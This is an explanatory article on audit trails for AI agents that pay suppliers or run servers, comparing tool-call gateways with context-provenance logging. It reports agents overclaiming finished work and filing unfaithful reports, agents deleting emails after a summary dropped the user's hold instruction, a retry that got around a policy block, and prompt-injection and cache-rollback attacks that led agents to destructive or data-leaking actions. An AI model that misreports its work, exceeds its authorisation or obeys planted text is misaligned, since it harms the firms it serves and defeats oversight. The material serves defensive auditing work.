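# Audit trails and state-transition logs for AI systems that act in finance and infrastructure

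## What an audit trail is, and what changes when a model starts the action

An audit trail is a chronological record that lets someone who was not present work out what happened in a computer system or a set of accounts. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an audit trail as a record sufficient to reconstruct the events around an operation "from inception to results". Accountants and system administrators have long used audit trails to track the actions of people and of programs that did the same thing every time they ran. Companies now also let language models start the action. A model may pay a supplier, refund a customer or restart a database, choosing the steps as it goes. Someone may later need to establish what it did, on whose authority, on what information and with what effect.

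### What an ordinary trail ties together

In accounting, an audit trail connects a figure in the books to the transactions behind it. The telecommunications standards body ATIS includes this sense among several in its glossary, describing a path of linked events that lets a reader trace the transactions that affected a record. For example, a clerk enters a supplier's invoice for €4,800, a manager approves it, the bank executes the transfer and the balance in the ledger falls. An auditor can trace the ledger entry back to the invoice and the manager's approval, or start with the invoice and check that it reached the ledger. Companies commonly have one person approve a payment and another make it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as a control in which the approval has its own independent record. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for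 card payments, likewise defines an audit log as an independently verifiable trail.

Computing has a similar list of essentials. NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin for system managers, recommends that an event record give the time, the user ID, the command or program, and the result. It also recommends recording the command's options, since an investigator learns far more from a delete command that names a log file as its target than from the command alone. For sensitive applications, it suggests keeping a copy of each changed record from before and after the change. NIST's current control on the content of audit records, reproduced on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page, lists six items: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved.

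Neither list includes an approval. Computer systems mostly establish authority through access control: if the account could issue the command, the system treats the command as permitted. So the ordinary trail ties an act to a person, a time, an authority and an effect, but the authority is often recorded in a different system from the rest. This works well enough while the account belongs to one employee who typed the command.

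### An agent and its records

Suppose the firm instructs an agent to settle the month's invoices. An *agent* is a language model that has tools and chooses which to call, in what order and with what arguments. It might look up each purchase order, compare the amounts and request a transfer. The model only produces text, so its request is a *tool call*, a structured message that names an operation and gives its details, such as paying €4,800 to a particular account for invoice 1182. The *harness* is the code around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. When the model requests a transfer, the harness contacts the bank. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "harness" for all the code that runs between one model call and the next.

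The *context* is everything the harness supplies to the model at one step. For an agent that looks after servers, this might be an alert, the last few hundred lines of the server's log, the team's instructions for outages and the output of the commands so far. *Provenance* is where a piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way. For example, the account number in the transfer request might have come from a PDF that the supplier emailed, which the harness converted to text and later shortened. If the number is wrong, the investigation will mostly consist of tracing those steps.

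A *state transition* is a change in a system from one recorded condition to another, such as a payment going from approved to executed or a server going from version 41 of its software to version 42. The *system of record* is the system whose data is authoritative. For the payment, this is the bank's ledger, so if the agent's log shows a transfer that the ledger lacks, no money moved. An *audit record* is a stored entry about one event, made so that others can rely on it later. The record of the €4,800 transfer, for example, contains its time, amount, payee, approver and bank reference. A job's *audit trail* is the ordered set of all its audit records.

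A *trace*, the step-by-step log that developers already use for debugging, looks much like an audit trail. If an agent takes nine minutes to restart a database, an engineer can open the trace to see which call hung. The team may sample its traces, edit them, or delete them after a week, which is fine for debugging.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) distinguishes audit trails from debugging traces by who reads them. Tracing tools are designed for a single, cooperative party that both produces and reads the log, whereas the reader of an audit trail may be in dispute with whoever wrote it. In one scenario, a coding agent deletes a production database, and investigators have to establish which tool call ran, which automatic check evaluated it and whether a human approved it. A debugging trace may well hold only the tool call. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study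 that replayed existing agent logs through a rule checker and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Traces lack a commitment about which fields they must hold, who may change them and how long they are kept. The file format is not the obstacle, since Shah and Kathrotia would send their own audit records through existing tracing infrastructure.

### What an agent breaks

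An auditor can read the code of a conventional payment program and infer what it must have done with a given invoice. This does not work for an agent, because the same prompt can yield different outputs. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) notes this variability. An instruction to settle the invoices therefore does not determine which calls the agent makes, and the auditor needs a record of that particular run, including failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log includes both actions but omits an earlier version of the email, which a policy check blocked, and the human approval that the agent obtained for a modified version on the second attempt. From this log, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a retry that got around the policy.

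The context also mixes the operator's instructions with text from strangers. An invoice, a web page or a line in a server log can contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. Shah and Kathrotia report such an attack on agents that manage servers. The attackers sent crafted requests that left misleading entries in the monitoring data, and the agents read those entries and compromised their own clusters. An ordinary audit trail records who issued a command but has no field for an outsider who influenced it without logging in. Filling that gap requires recording what was in the model's context. *Reasoning provenance* is one name for this kind of record. In an example about a database failure, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a record that holds the specific passages that entered the agent's context, rather than a list of the sources it could have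 searched.

One approval can also lead to more than one execution. Suppose the manager approves the €4,800 transfer, the bank accepts it, and the harness crashes before it stores the result. On restart, the agent finds an approved invoice with no payment against it and pays again. Each payment, viewed alone, has a genuine approval. Shah and Kathrotia cite work on this failure, which can occur when an agent retries, replans, delegates or resumes after a crash. In that work, single-use tokens did not prevent the failure because the system issued a new token each time. The remedy was for the issuer to keep a lasting count of how many times each approval had led to an execution.

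Not every call needs its own signature. Zhao argues that an approval for a defined batch remains checkable, and that asking a person to confirm actions one at a time may invite automation bias, the habit of approving whatever the machine proposes. The record of a batch approval must include the batch's scope, down to the payees and amounts, and the number of actions.

The user ID in a log may also belong to someone who had no part in the action, because agents often act under an employee's account or one that several people and programs share. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a record to include the full chain of delegation, not only the acting identity. Nian and colleagues describe a typical chain that runs from the user to the agent, then to an add-on skill, a tool and an outside service. Adding a field for the agent's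 name is of limited help. *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026) acknowledges that the actor field in its logging system does not prove authorship. Certain events carry the actor "assistant" even when a human operator triggered them, and some older entries hold identities that a programmer had written into the code.

Some of these problems are older than AI models. Scheduled payment programs have run under shared accounts for decades, and they too can pay twice after a crash. An older US government manual, *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, already called for enough detail to trace an event to the individual or process that acted, or "on whose behalf the actions were taken". The larger change is that a sentence in an invoice can alter the steps a model takes. A scheduled program does not change its plan in this way, so nobody had to keep the invoice's wording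 to explain the program's behaviour.

### Four questions about any record

Zhao observes that people often present tamper-evident logs as audit trails. These logs make it possible to detect whether a record was later altered, but they leave three other questions open.

An audit trail has *integrity* if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries unnoticed. Cryptography handles this fairly well, for instance with hash chains, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the previous one.

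*Completeness* means that every relevant event produced a record. Zhao distinguishes it from integrity with an invented teaching case. A firm's mail gateway shows that an agent's account sent four external emails with attachments in March. The agent's own log has valid signatures and an unbroken chain, but it records only three. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its log does not cover, the entry may have gone missing, or a human may have been using the same account. Financial auditors know the distinction from the international standard ISA 315, which treats "the recorded events happened" and "every event was recorded" as separate assertions. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, which protects only the events that reach it.

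A record can also be intact and false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding harness a hash chain over its own record, then made it write a false record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28, because a hash chain can only show that an entry has not changed since the harness wrote it. Checking whether the entry is true requires a record from another writer. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks, and in all of them the harness was the only writer. Language models made those judgements from the source code, so the count deserves some caution, but models from two vendors agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, and neither found a framework whose record an outsider could check.

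Nian and colleagues define *accountability* as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility, and *auditability* as the property of the system that makes this possible. By these definitions, good records are necessary for accountability but not sufficient. If a chat window logs a click on "confirm" under a manager's account, Zhao would conclude only that the interface logged a confirmation under that account. The log does not establish what the manager understood or who is legally responsible. Shah and Kathrotia similarly distinguish tracing a failure to a technical step from allocating blame for it.

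Responsibility for keeping the records is easier to assign, though assigning it doesn't determine who refunds the second €4,800. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes developers responsible for building the logging and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting it. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the layer that coordinates them must keep the trails coherent.

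### Four views of what to record

Bindschaedler and colleagues place the record at the tool call. They intercept each call and bind the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, the execution and the effect into a single event. Shah and Kathrotia argue for a wider record, because the cause of a bad payment may lie many steps earlier, in a planted instruction or in a summary that dropped the user's spending limit. They want the harness to write an entry whenever information moves between the context, the session history, the agent's long-term memory and the outside world.

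In Nakajima's design, the program computes its current state from the log, so any change to that state has to begin as a log entry. *ESAA* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) applies this idea by letting the model emit only structured intentions, which ordinary code validates and records. Related designs appear in *L3M* (2026), which stores a decision before starting the activity it calls for, and in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), a working toolkit. Zhao and Dai and colleagues care most about whether someone who distrusts the operator can check the record. They consider it essential to have a second record written outside the agent's control, for example by a mail gateway or in a ledger of the traffic between harness and model.

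Several of the proposals already combine these approaches. Bindschaedler and colleagues record at the tool call and publish fingerprints of their log on a public blockchain so that outsiders can verify it. Shah and Kathrotia include tool calls among the movements they log, and chain the entries. A payments firm could keep the tool calls and the context behind each one, then compare both with the bank's ledger every night. It would have to pay for the storage and extra engineering, and still decide which record prevails when two differ.

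## The case for recording each action where it is carried out

The simplest reason to record at the tool call is that the agent's effects on the outside world begin there. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Its design routes every tool call through a gateway, a program that logs the call and the decision to allow or refuse it. As with ordinary commands, the log has to include the arguments, because the same "scale" command can add copies of a service or, with the number set to zero, take it offline.

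A gateway can also log actions that never went ahead. The scheme in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records every decision, whether or not the action proceeds. If a lawful but consequential action goes to a person for review, the scheme records both the agent's proposal and that person's decision. It would also have recorded the blocked email in Nian and colleagues' example.

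### Entries that do not rely on the model's account

The gateway is ordinary code, so its entries do not depend on how the model describes its own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the execution record and found that the reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, regardless of how the session went.

Agents not only leave routine steps out of their summaries, which may be harmless, but also claim to have finished work they have not done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

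*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a mistake that a log of tool calls could have revealed. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to a branch of the main code repository and reported "Done". But the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch, in a contributor's own copy of the repository. The upload command names its destination, so a log entry written by code would show the mistake regardless of what the agent reported.

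Code can also write false log entries, as Dai and colleagues showed by altering a harness. But that requires a fault or an attack, whereas a model's summary can be wrong even when the system is working normally.

Recording at the tool call also works with any model that can request tools. The request has the same basic form whichever company supplies the model, so a firm can change suppliers and keep the same log format. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records partly because its form varies between suppliers.

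### A working gateway

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source implementation. In its motivating example, an agent is asked to summarise customer feedback. Text hidden in the feedback leads the model to request a database command that reads the table of users and then deletes a table called "audit_log". A system that logs calls only after they run could not prevent this.

AEGIS modifies the software library through which the agent communicates with its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the call to the gateway. The gateway extracts the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 attack patterns and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or marks it as pending. A pending call suspends the agent while a reviewer reads the full arguments and decides. AEGIS signs records of these decisions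 and links them in a hash chain.

AEGIS can be installed with a couple of lines of code and supports 14 agent frameworks across three programming languages. In the team's tests, it blocked all 48 attacks the team had assembled, wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The delay matters little, since a model commonly takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The perfect blocking score is less informative, because the attacks used known techniques and the team accepts that new variants may get through.

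To use AEGIS for payments, a firm would need to add a rule that detects changed bank accounts, since none of the existing attack patterns does. The reviewer has only five minutes before the request times out, and phoning a supplier to check its bank details can easily take longer. More seriously, AEGIS does not cover calls that bypass the modified library. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AEGIS, add that its records capture the immediate caller but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

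### Eight fields and the questions they answer

A gateway could log every call and still omit the details an investigator needs to reconstruct an action. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a call to a database but leaves out the query and the data returned. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore specify eight fields for each event in their Agent Flight Recorder.

| Field | What it holds | Later question |
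|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | What did the agent try to do? |
| Policy evaluation | The rules applied, their verdicts and the policy version | Did the action pass the checks in force at the time? |
| Human approval | The approver, the time and the prompt on the approver's screen | Who authorised the action, and on what description of it? |
| Execution | The exact command or request sent to the tool | What actually ran? |
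| Effects | The return value, change of state, external response or error | What changed? |
| Context provenance | Hashes of retrieved sources, earlier tool outputs and the environment | What information fed into the action, and was this a test or production system? |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, tool wrappers and add-on skills | Which software was running? |
| Delegation provenance | The requesting agent, a link to its own log and the scope of its authority | Who asked for the action, and were they entitled to? |

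The action a model intends can differ from the action a tool executes. For example, the model might propose a transfer in euros, and the payment tool might convert it to dollars at the wrong rate. An investigator needs a record of both to see that the error came from the tool, because the executed request alone makes it look like the model's error.

The approval field includes the prompt because a manager can approve only what is on the screen. If the screen showed "Pay invoice 2207?" without the account number, the click is weak evidence that the manager accepted the new account. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend that, in production, the approval carry a cryptographic signature or token tying the approver to the specific action. This is much harder to fake than a name in a text field.

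The effects field records the observable outcome, not the agent's interpretation of it. Even an accurate entry may leave out something the user cares about. In another case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. The search page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. A log of the edit would correctly show that it had succeeded, but the searches would also have to be logged to show that users still saw 100 results.

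Recording context provenance and delegation provenance requires information from outside the call itself, namely which documents the agent retrieved and, where one agent works for another, which entry in the other agent's log records the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar list of fields and identifies provenance links as the ones that require the most resources to record and query at scale. It also calls for recording the state of the delegation chain at the time of the call, since the final access token does not show how the authority reached the agent.

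One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. A firm that drops rarely used fields to save money may therefore be unable to check some rules later.

### A proposed common format

The Flight Recorder is one team's design, and an auditor who deals with several vendors would prefer a common format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body. Version 01, dated 19 August 2026, requires twelve fields in every record. Five fix the record's place in the sequence: its ID, its time, its session, and the ID and hash of the record before it. Three describe the agent: its identifier, its software version and a "trust level" that reflects how thoroughly cryptography backs its identity. The other four give the action's type, details,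 outcome and phase.

The phase shows whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Sharif added it because a log written entirely after the fact could meet every requirement of the first version without evidence that a check had prevented an action. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, the new version requires an entry before any action that moves money, and a second entry should record the result afterwards.

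The draft requires more detail than the Flight Recorder about sequence and identity, but less about substance. Details of human intervention, the model's identifier and a hash of the agent's input are optional. To protect privacy, the draft bars raw inputs and outputs from audit records, so the arguments of a tool call appear only as a hash. An operator that wants to keep the raw data must store it in a separate system. If that system loses the data, an auditor can confirm that a payment call took place but cannot learn which account it named.

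The draft's example has this limitation. It follows a £500 transfer through six records, including a sanctions check, an authorisation and the payment call. None of them shows the payee or the account in readable form. There is a separate record for the sanctions service's response but not for the payment service's.

This format is a proposal by a single author, Sharif of CyberSecAI. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard, so following it would not give a vendor a recognised standard to cite. Sharif intends it for the standards track, but the IETF's status page for the first version lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream. Version 01 expires on 19 February 2027, and its standard notice allows people to cite it only as "work in progress".

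### A supplier payment, record by record

In an invented example, a supplier emails a firm to say that its bank details have changed, and the firm's agent proposes paying the supplier's $18,400 invoice into the new account. Emails like this are a common method of fraud, so the firm's policy is to hold any payment to an account changed in the last 30 days. Bindschaedler and colleagues would bind all eight fields into a single event, but this payment waits nearly two hours for a decision. The firm therefore writes five records, each with the same payment ID.

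| Record | Time | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 10:02:14 | Transfer of $18,400 to the supplier, account ending 7731, for invoice 2207; hashes of the invoice and of the email with the new bank details; agent version and deployment ID |
| Hold | 10:02:15 | Rule on changed bank details, version 6; verdict "escalate"; status "held" |
| Verification | 11:40:00 | Clerk's ID; call to the supplier on the number in the original contract; supplier's confirmation of the account ending 7731 |
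| Approval | 11:52:30 | Manager's signed approval of this payee, account, amount and invoice; text of the approval screen; valid for one payment until 17:00 |
| Execution | 11:53:02 | Request as sent to the bank; ID of the approval; bank's reference; matching debit of $18,400 in the bank's ledger |

The verification record has to include the phone number the clerk called. If the clerk had called the number in the email, a fraudster might have answered and confirmed the account. Neither schema has a dedicated field for this call. The closest match in Sharif's draft is an optional entry for sanctions screening, which records the provider, time and result. A firm could add a similar entry for bank details.

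The execution record includes the approval's ID and the details of the request, so an auditor can check that the firm paid the account the manager approved. If the agent had changed the account number at 11:53, the approval would still be genuine but would not match the payment.

If the trail stops at the hold, the firm's finance director cannot learn from it whether the $18,400 left the firm's account. The "held" record establishes only that the gateway reached a verdict on one request at 10:02. Likewise, in Sharif's draft, the outcome "escalated" in an entry written before the action records the decision, not the result of the payment. Even "success" in such an entry means only that the payment had permission to proceed.

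The money could have left despite the hold. Someone may have set the gateway to log its verdicts without enforcing them, in which case the request went on to the bank. The agent may have run a script that contacted the bank directly, bypassing the gateway. An employee may have seen the overdue invoice and paid it through the bank's website. In all of these cases, the hold record would be accurate and unaltered. To show that no money moved, the firm needs the bank's ledger for every account it could have paid from, covering the whole period in question. If the ledger shows a debit of $18,400 at 10:04, the firm has lost the money, and the hold record can help it work out how.

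The phase field does not close this gap. Sharif treats an entry written before the action as proof that a check came first, but the recorder itself supplies the phase label. The draft's validation rules test whether a refused decision is labelled "pre_execution". They do not test when the recorder wrote the entry, so a mislabelled entry could pass. The draft forbids mislabelling and offers an optional timestamp from an outside authority, which an auditor could compare with the time of the debit. A firm that makes large payments has good reason to treat that option as compulsory.

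### From the action to the approved model

If the agent should never have proposed the payment, the firm will want to know which model proposed it and whether anyone had approved that model for the job. The Flight Recorder's code provenance covers the agent program, its tools and its skills, but does not list the model. Many firms use a model that runs on another company's servers, so a hash of their own program would stay the same if the model changed.

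*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an audit trail that covers a model from its training data to its use in production. A "DeploymentCompleted" event marks when a model version went live, and "ServingConfigChanged" marks a later change to its prompts, settings or connected tools. People also write entries. An "Approval" authorises a model version for a stated use, a "RiskWaiver" allows a temporary or limited exception to the usual controls, and an "Attestation" is a formal statement, for instance that an evaluation is complete. These entries include the person responsible, the reasons and any conditions.

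A deployment ID connects the two trails. In the invented example, suppose the payment's proposal record includes deployment ID 14. The lifecycle trail shows that deployment 14 used version 3 of the model, that the head of finance approved version 3 for invoices of up to $25,000, and that an engineer changed its prompt four days before the payment. The payment is within the approved limit, but the approval predates the current prompt. An auditor who had only the tool calls would not know that the prompt had changed.

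Ojewale and colleagues work through a similar inquiry at a fictional bank. A customer follows a chatbot's advice on mortgages, and the bank's underwriters later find that the recommended product was unsuitable. The bank needs to know which version of the model the customer used, which prompts and settings were active and who had approved them. Many organisations keep these facts in separate places, such as email threads, configuration files and release software logs. With a single trail, the bank can look up the deployment and read the events in order. It can also automatically check a rule, such as that no high-risk model goes live before it is approved.

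The lifecycle trail supplements the record of tool calls. Nian and colleagues point out that it covers events in the model's lifecycle but not what an agent does during a run, such as calling tools, retrying or delegating. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their records show the order of events but not what caused them. The engineer's change came before the payment, but that alone does not show that the agent would have acted differently under the old prompt.

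### Whether structured fields help an investigator

Filling in all of these fields takes effort, and Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much they help an investigator. They generated artificial agent logs, planted failures in them, and ran the same queries in two ways, by searching a plain log for keywords and by looking up specific fields in a log that used their own format. They measured *precision*, the share of the returned entries that were relevant.

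In one scenario, a malicious document had led an agent to take a destructive action. For a question about the policy check on that action, the keyword search returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct (a precision of 0.013). For a question about whether one agent had delegated the action to another, it returned all 13 delegation events in the log, and again only one was correct (0.077). The field lookups returned only correct entries for both questions (1.0). The keyword search also failed completely to reconstruct the chain of events, because the plain log had no links between its entries.

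The gap was much smaller in a second scenario, in which an agent acted on the wrong environment. Searching for the word "staging" returned two entries instead of one, which would take an investigator a few extra seconds to check. Reading 79 entries is tedious but possible. Structured fields would save far more time in a log of many thousands of actions, or for a firm that wants to run the same check every night.

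The test is weak evidence for the size of the benefit. The team planted the failures, wrote the queries and ran each test once. A score of 1.0 is almost guaranteed when the same people choose what a field contains and then look it up. The baseline was plain JSON, a simple text format, rather than a mature audit system. The team accepts that the query tool accounts for some of the improvement, so a better search of the plain log might have narrowed the gap.

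Real incidents are also messier than planted ones. The team replayed five traces from a real coding agent, with 38 events in total, but only to measure the recorder's speed. Those traces contained no approvals or delegations, so the study did not test those two fields on real activity.

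## The case for recording what enters and leaves the model's context

Even a complete log of tool calls can leave a bad payment unexplained. Suppose a clerk starts the month's payment run by telling the agent not to pay any supplier whose bank details have changed until she has checked them. Later in the run, the conversation grows too long for the model, so the harness replaces it with a summary that omits her instruction. The agent then requests a transfer to a supplier's new account, which she hasn't checked. The log correctly records the payee, amount and time, but not why the agent stopped following her instruction.

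Shah and Kathrotia would look for the cause in how the harness moved information between the context and three other places. The session history is the full transcript of the run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. Persistent memory holds entries for later runs, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages or a payment system. The harness keeps the audit log separate from all three, in a store the agent cannot modify, because the agent can write to its own memory and a rollback can cut the session history short.

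### Eight transfers and three ways they fail

Shah and Kathrotia list eight kinds of transfer. An *observation* brings text from the environment into the context, and *context assembly* adds rule files, tool descriptions and stored memories. *Compaction* replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary or a placeholder. A *memory write* saves something for later runs, and *consolidation* merges saved entries. An *action* changes the environment. A *rollback* restores an earlier state, and *delegation* passes a task and some of the context to another agent.

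A transfer can let in unchecked content, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. It can lose information in a rewrite, as the clerk's summary did. It can also restore a system only partly, for instance by undoing a change to a file but leaving a memory the agent saved at the same time. Shah and Kathrotia specify a record and a check for each transfer. The last column below gives the median delay they measured for each, excluding model calls.

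| Transfer | What the harness records | Check | Delay (millionths of a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Source and hash of each piece of text, labels for trust and sensitivity, the tool call that produced it | Code carries the labels forward | 16.0 |
| Context assembly | Hashes of rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories; which rules have a control behind them | Code compares hashes and decides from the labels which memories to admit | 12.5 |
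| Compaction | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped; pointer to the full transcript | Code matches identifiers; a model looks for each constraint | 81.6 |
| Memory write | Source text, writer, authority label, result of any verification | Code checks the source; a model assigns the label | 15.2 |
| Consolidation | Source entries, authority label, entries replaced or revoked | Code checks the sources and revocations; a model assigns the label | 15.3 |
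| Action | Tool, arguments, origin of the inputs, approval and how often it has been used | Code checks policy and permissions; a model may predict the outcome | 22.1 |
| Rollback | Identifiers of the restored snapshots and of the model server's cache; effects already committed | Code matches the identifiers | 14.9 |
| Delegation | Task, inputs and permissions passed on; result returned | Code checks that the second agent has no permission the first one lacks | 15.3 |

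Code does most of the checking because it is fast and does not follow planted instructions. But code cannot determine whether "hold changed accounts for review" preserves the clerk's instruction, so a model must make that check, and an attacker could try to manipulate that model with hidden text too. Shah and Kathrotia would therefore extract the user's constraints from her own messages before any outside text enters the context. They would also log the checking model's prompt and answer.

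The harness also has to attach the source labels itself when a tool returns a result. Shah and Kathrotia cite a replay study in which a single planted line defeated a naive provenance check in most runs the check would otherwise have flagged.

Trust labels are hard to assign when a summary mixes sources. If the summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page makes the entire summary untrusted. If it has no label, later checks have no trust level to use. Summarising trusted and untrusted text separately avoids both problems but adds work for the harness.

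### What summaries leave out

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent obeyed in all 100 sessions until the harness summarised the conversation. They then told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction. When they repeated the instruction straight after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. A record showing that a constraint was still in the agent's context therefore does not prove that the agent obeyed it.

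In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long conversations and checked whether they survived. The summarising methods kept 17% on average, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, kept 98% in its best condition and 6.7% in its worst. The team also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software issue reports, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those. Constraints on how to reach an answer survived least often.

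Most of the summarisers in that study were open-weight models, but stronger models can also lose information when they summarise. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long tasks. One task was to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and about two were missing after the tenth.

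When compaction drops a rule, the loss is hard to notice because the agent usually keeps working normally. Among the models that compacted often enough to judge, the two with the largest context windows had task scores that barely changed whether the harness compacted early or late. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files to recover the goal and its progress, but the rules exist only in the conversation. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone ("Ask me before paying a changed account" would be one) about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

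According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents compact their context by having a language model summarise it, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

To prevent this loss, Wang and colleagues use a small model that reads only the user's messages, keeps a list of constraints and adds that list to every summary. This method retained more than 90% of the constraints. The harness can also compare the list with each new summary and record what is missing, which makes any loss auditable. In the clerk's case, the compaction record would show that her instruction was in force before the summary and absent afterwards.

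### Memories without their sources

A stored memory can keep a claim but lose the reason for treating it with caution. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this *authority collapse*. For example, an agent may update a user's profile if she says she lives in Seattle, but should not if a third party reports it. Both conversations can produce the same stored sentence.

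Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations, with each pair containing the same claim from different sources. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing products, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory implied more authority than its source allowed. On average, this happened in 17.8% of the cases where the source lacked authority. In another 74.0%, the memory system did not store the claim, and in the remaining 8.2% it stored the claim with its limits intact. So when the systems kept such a claim, they removed its limits about two times in three. The one combination with no failures stored none of the 350 claims.

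Models given a stripped memory and a task that called for it took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases. Mentioning the source in the memory's text lowered this rate only to 40.5%. A separate authority label lowered it to 5.8%, and the label and the text together lowered it to 2.7%. In a complete pipeline with automatic labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. An auditor would want the label too, because the memory's wording may not reveal where the claim came from.

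Shah and Kathrotia cite this result for consolidation, by which they mean merging stored entries. Zhan and colleagues use "consolidation" to mean writing memories from a conversation, so the figures from Zhan and colleagues apply at least as much to writing memories as to merging them.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a deployment whose merging step rebuilt the details of each combined entry from a fixed list of fields. This silently dropped any provenance not on the list, including a tag that another team relied on. The developers added an automatic test that fails if provenance goes missing. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a design in which an updated entry inherits the source pointers of both the old entry and the new evidence.

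### Rollbacks that leave something on the server

When a model reads a long prompt, the server can save its intermediate calculations in a *KV cache* so that it does not have to repeat them at the next step. Suppose an agent reads a malicious document, and the application then rejects that line of work and deletes it, including the document, from the transcript, but the server keeps the cache. The next request does not contain the document, but the model still uses calculations based on it.

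Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether a deleted branch could still affect a model through its cache, using seven open-weight models. In each case, a rejected branch named an attacker's address, the application deleted the branch, and the model then chose where to send a sensitive file. The model sent it to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases, but in none when they rebuilt the cache from the cleaned transcript and sent exactly the same final request. All 25 failures also disappeared when they replaced the attacker's name in the cached text with neutral words of the same length, so the cause was the stored content rather than its length or position.

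The 25 cases do not measure how often deployed agents fail. Two models failed in all nine of their cases and three never failed. The problem occurs only if a server session keeps its cache after the rollback. Many high-volume servers reuse cached text only if it appears in the new request, and Zhang and Yang exempt those servers. Zhang and Yang could not determine how commercial providers' hidden caches behave.

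But where the problem exists, an ordinary log will not show it. Zhang and Yang reproduced the failure with the rollback feature of LangGraph, a popular agent framework. The feature had restored the transcript correctly, so an investigator reading it would find nothing wrong. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the rollback record to link the restored snapshots to a particular server cache. If a provider does not reveal its cache, the harness records that fact and resends the whole prompt in a way that avoids the old cache.

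### A failure in five steps

Shah and Kathrotia trace a hypothetical failure through their records. An agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The page is long enough to trigger compaction, and the summary drops one of the user's constraints. The agent saves some of the page to memory. In a later session, the harness loads that memory and the agent takes a prohibited action. The harness then rolls back the workspace, but the server keeps its cache.

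An auditor would start from the prohibited action and work backwards. The action record lists the pieces of text that went into the request. One has an identifier that also appears in the context assembly record, which shows that it came from memory. The memory write record gives that entry's source, which the observation record identifies as an untrusted web page. The compaction record lists the missing constraint. The rollback record shows that nobody tied the restored workspace to a fresh cache, so the auditor knows the session is still unsafe to use. A tool log might contain the web page visit and the prohibited action, possibly weeks apart, with nothing to connect them.

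The records establish what was in the model's context, but not why it acted. In this chain, the planted instruction and the lost constraint are both plausible causes, and the agent might have refused if either had been different. An auditor can at least see both in the records. No one has measured how often such a chain occurs, and Shah and Kathrotia note that no single benchmark yet combines hidden instructions, lossy summaries, authority collapse and incomplete rollback.

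### A test with planted faults

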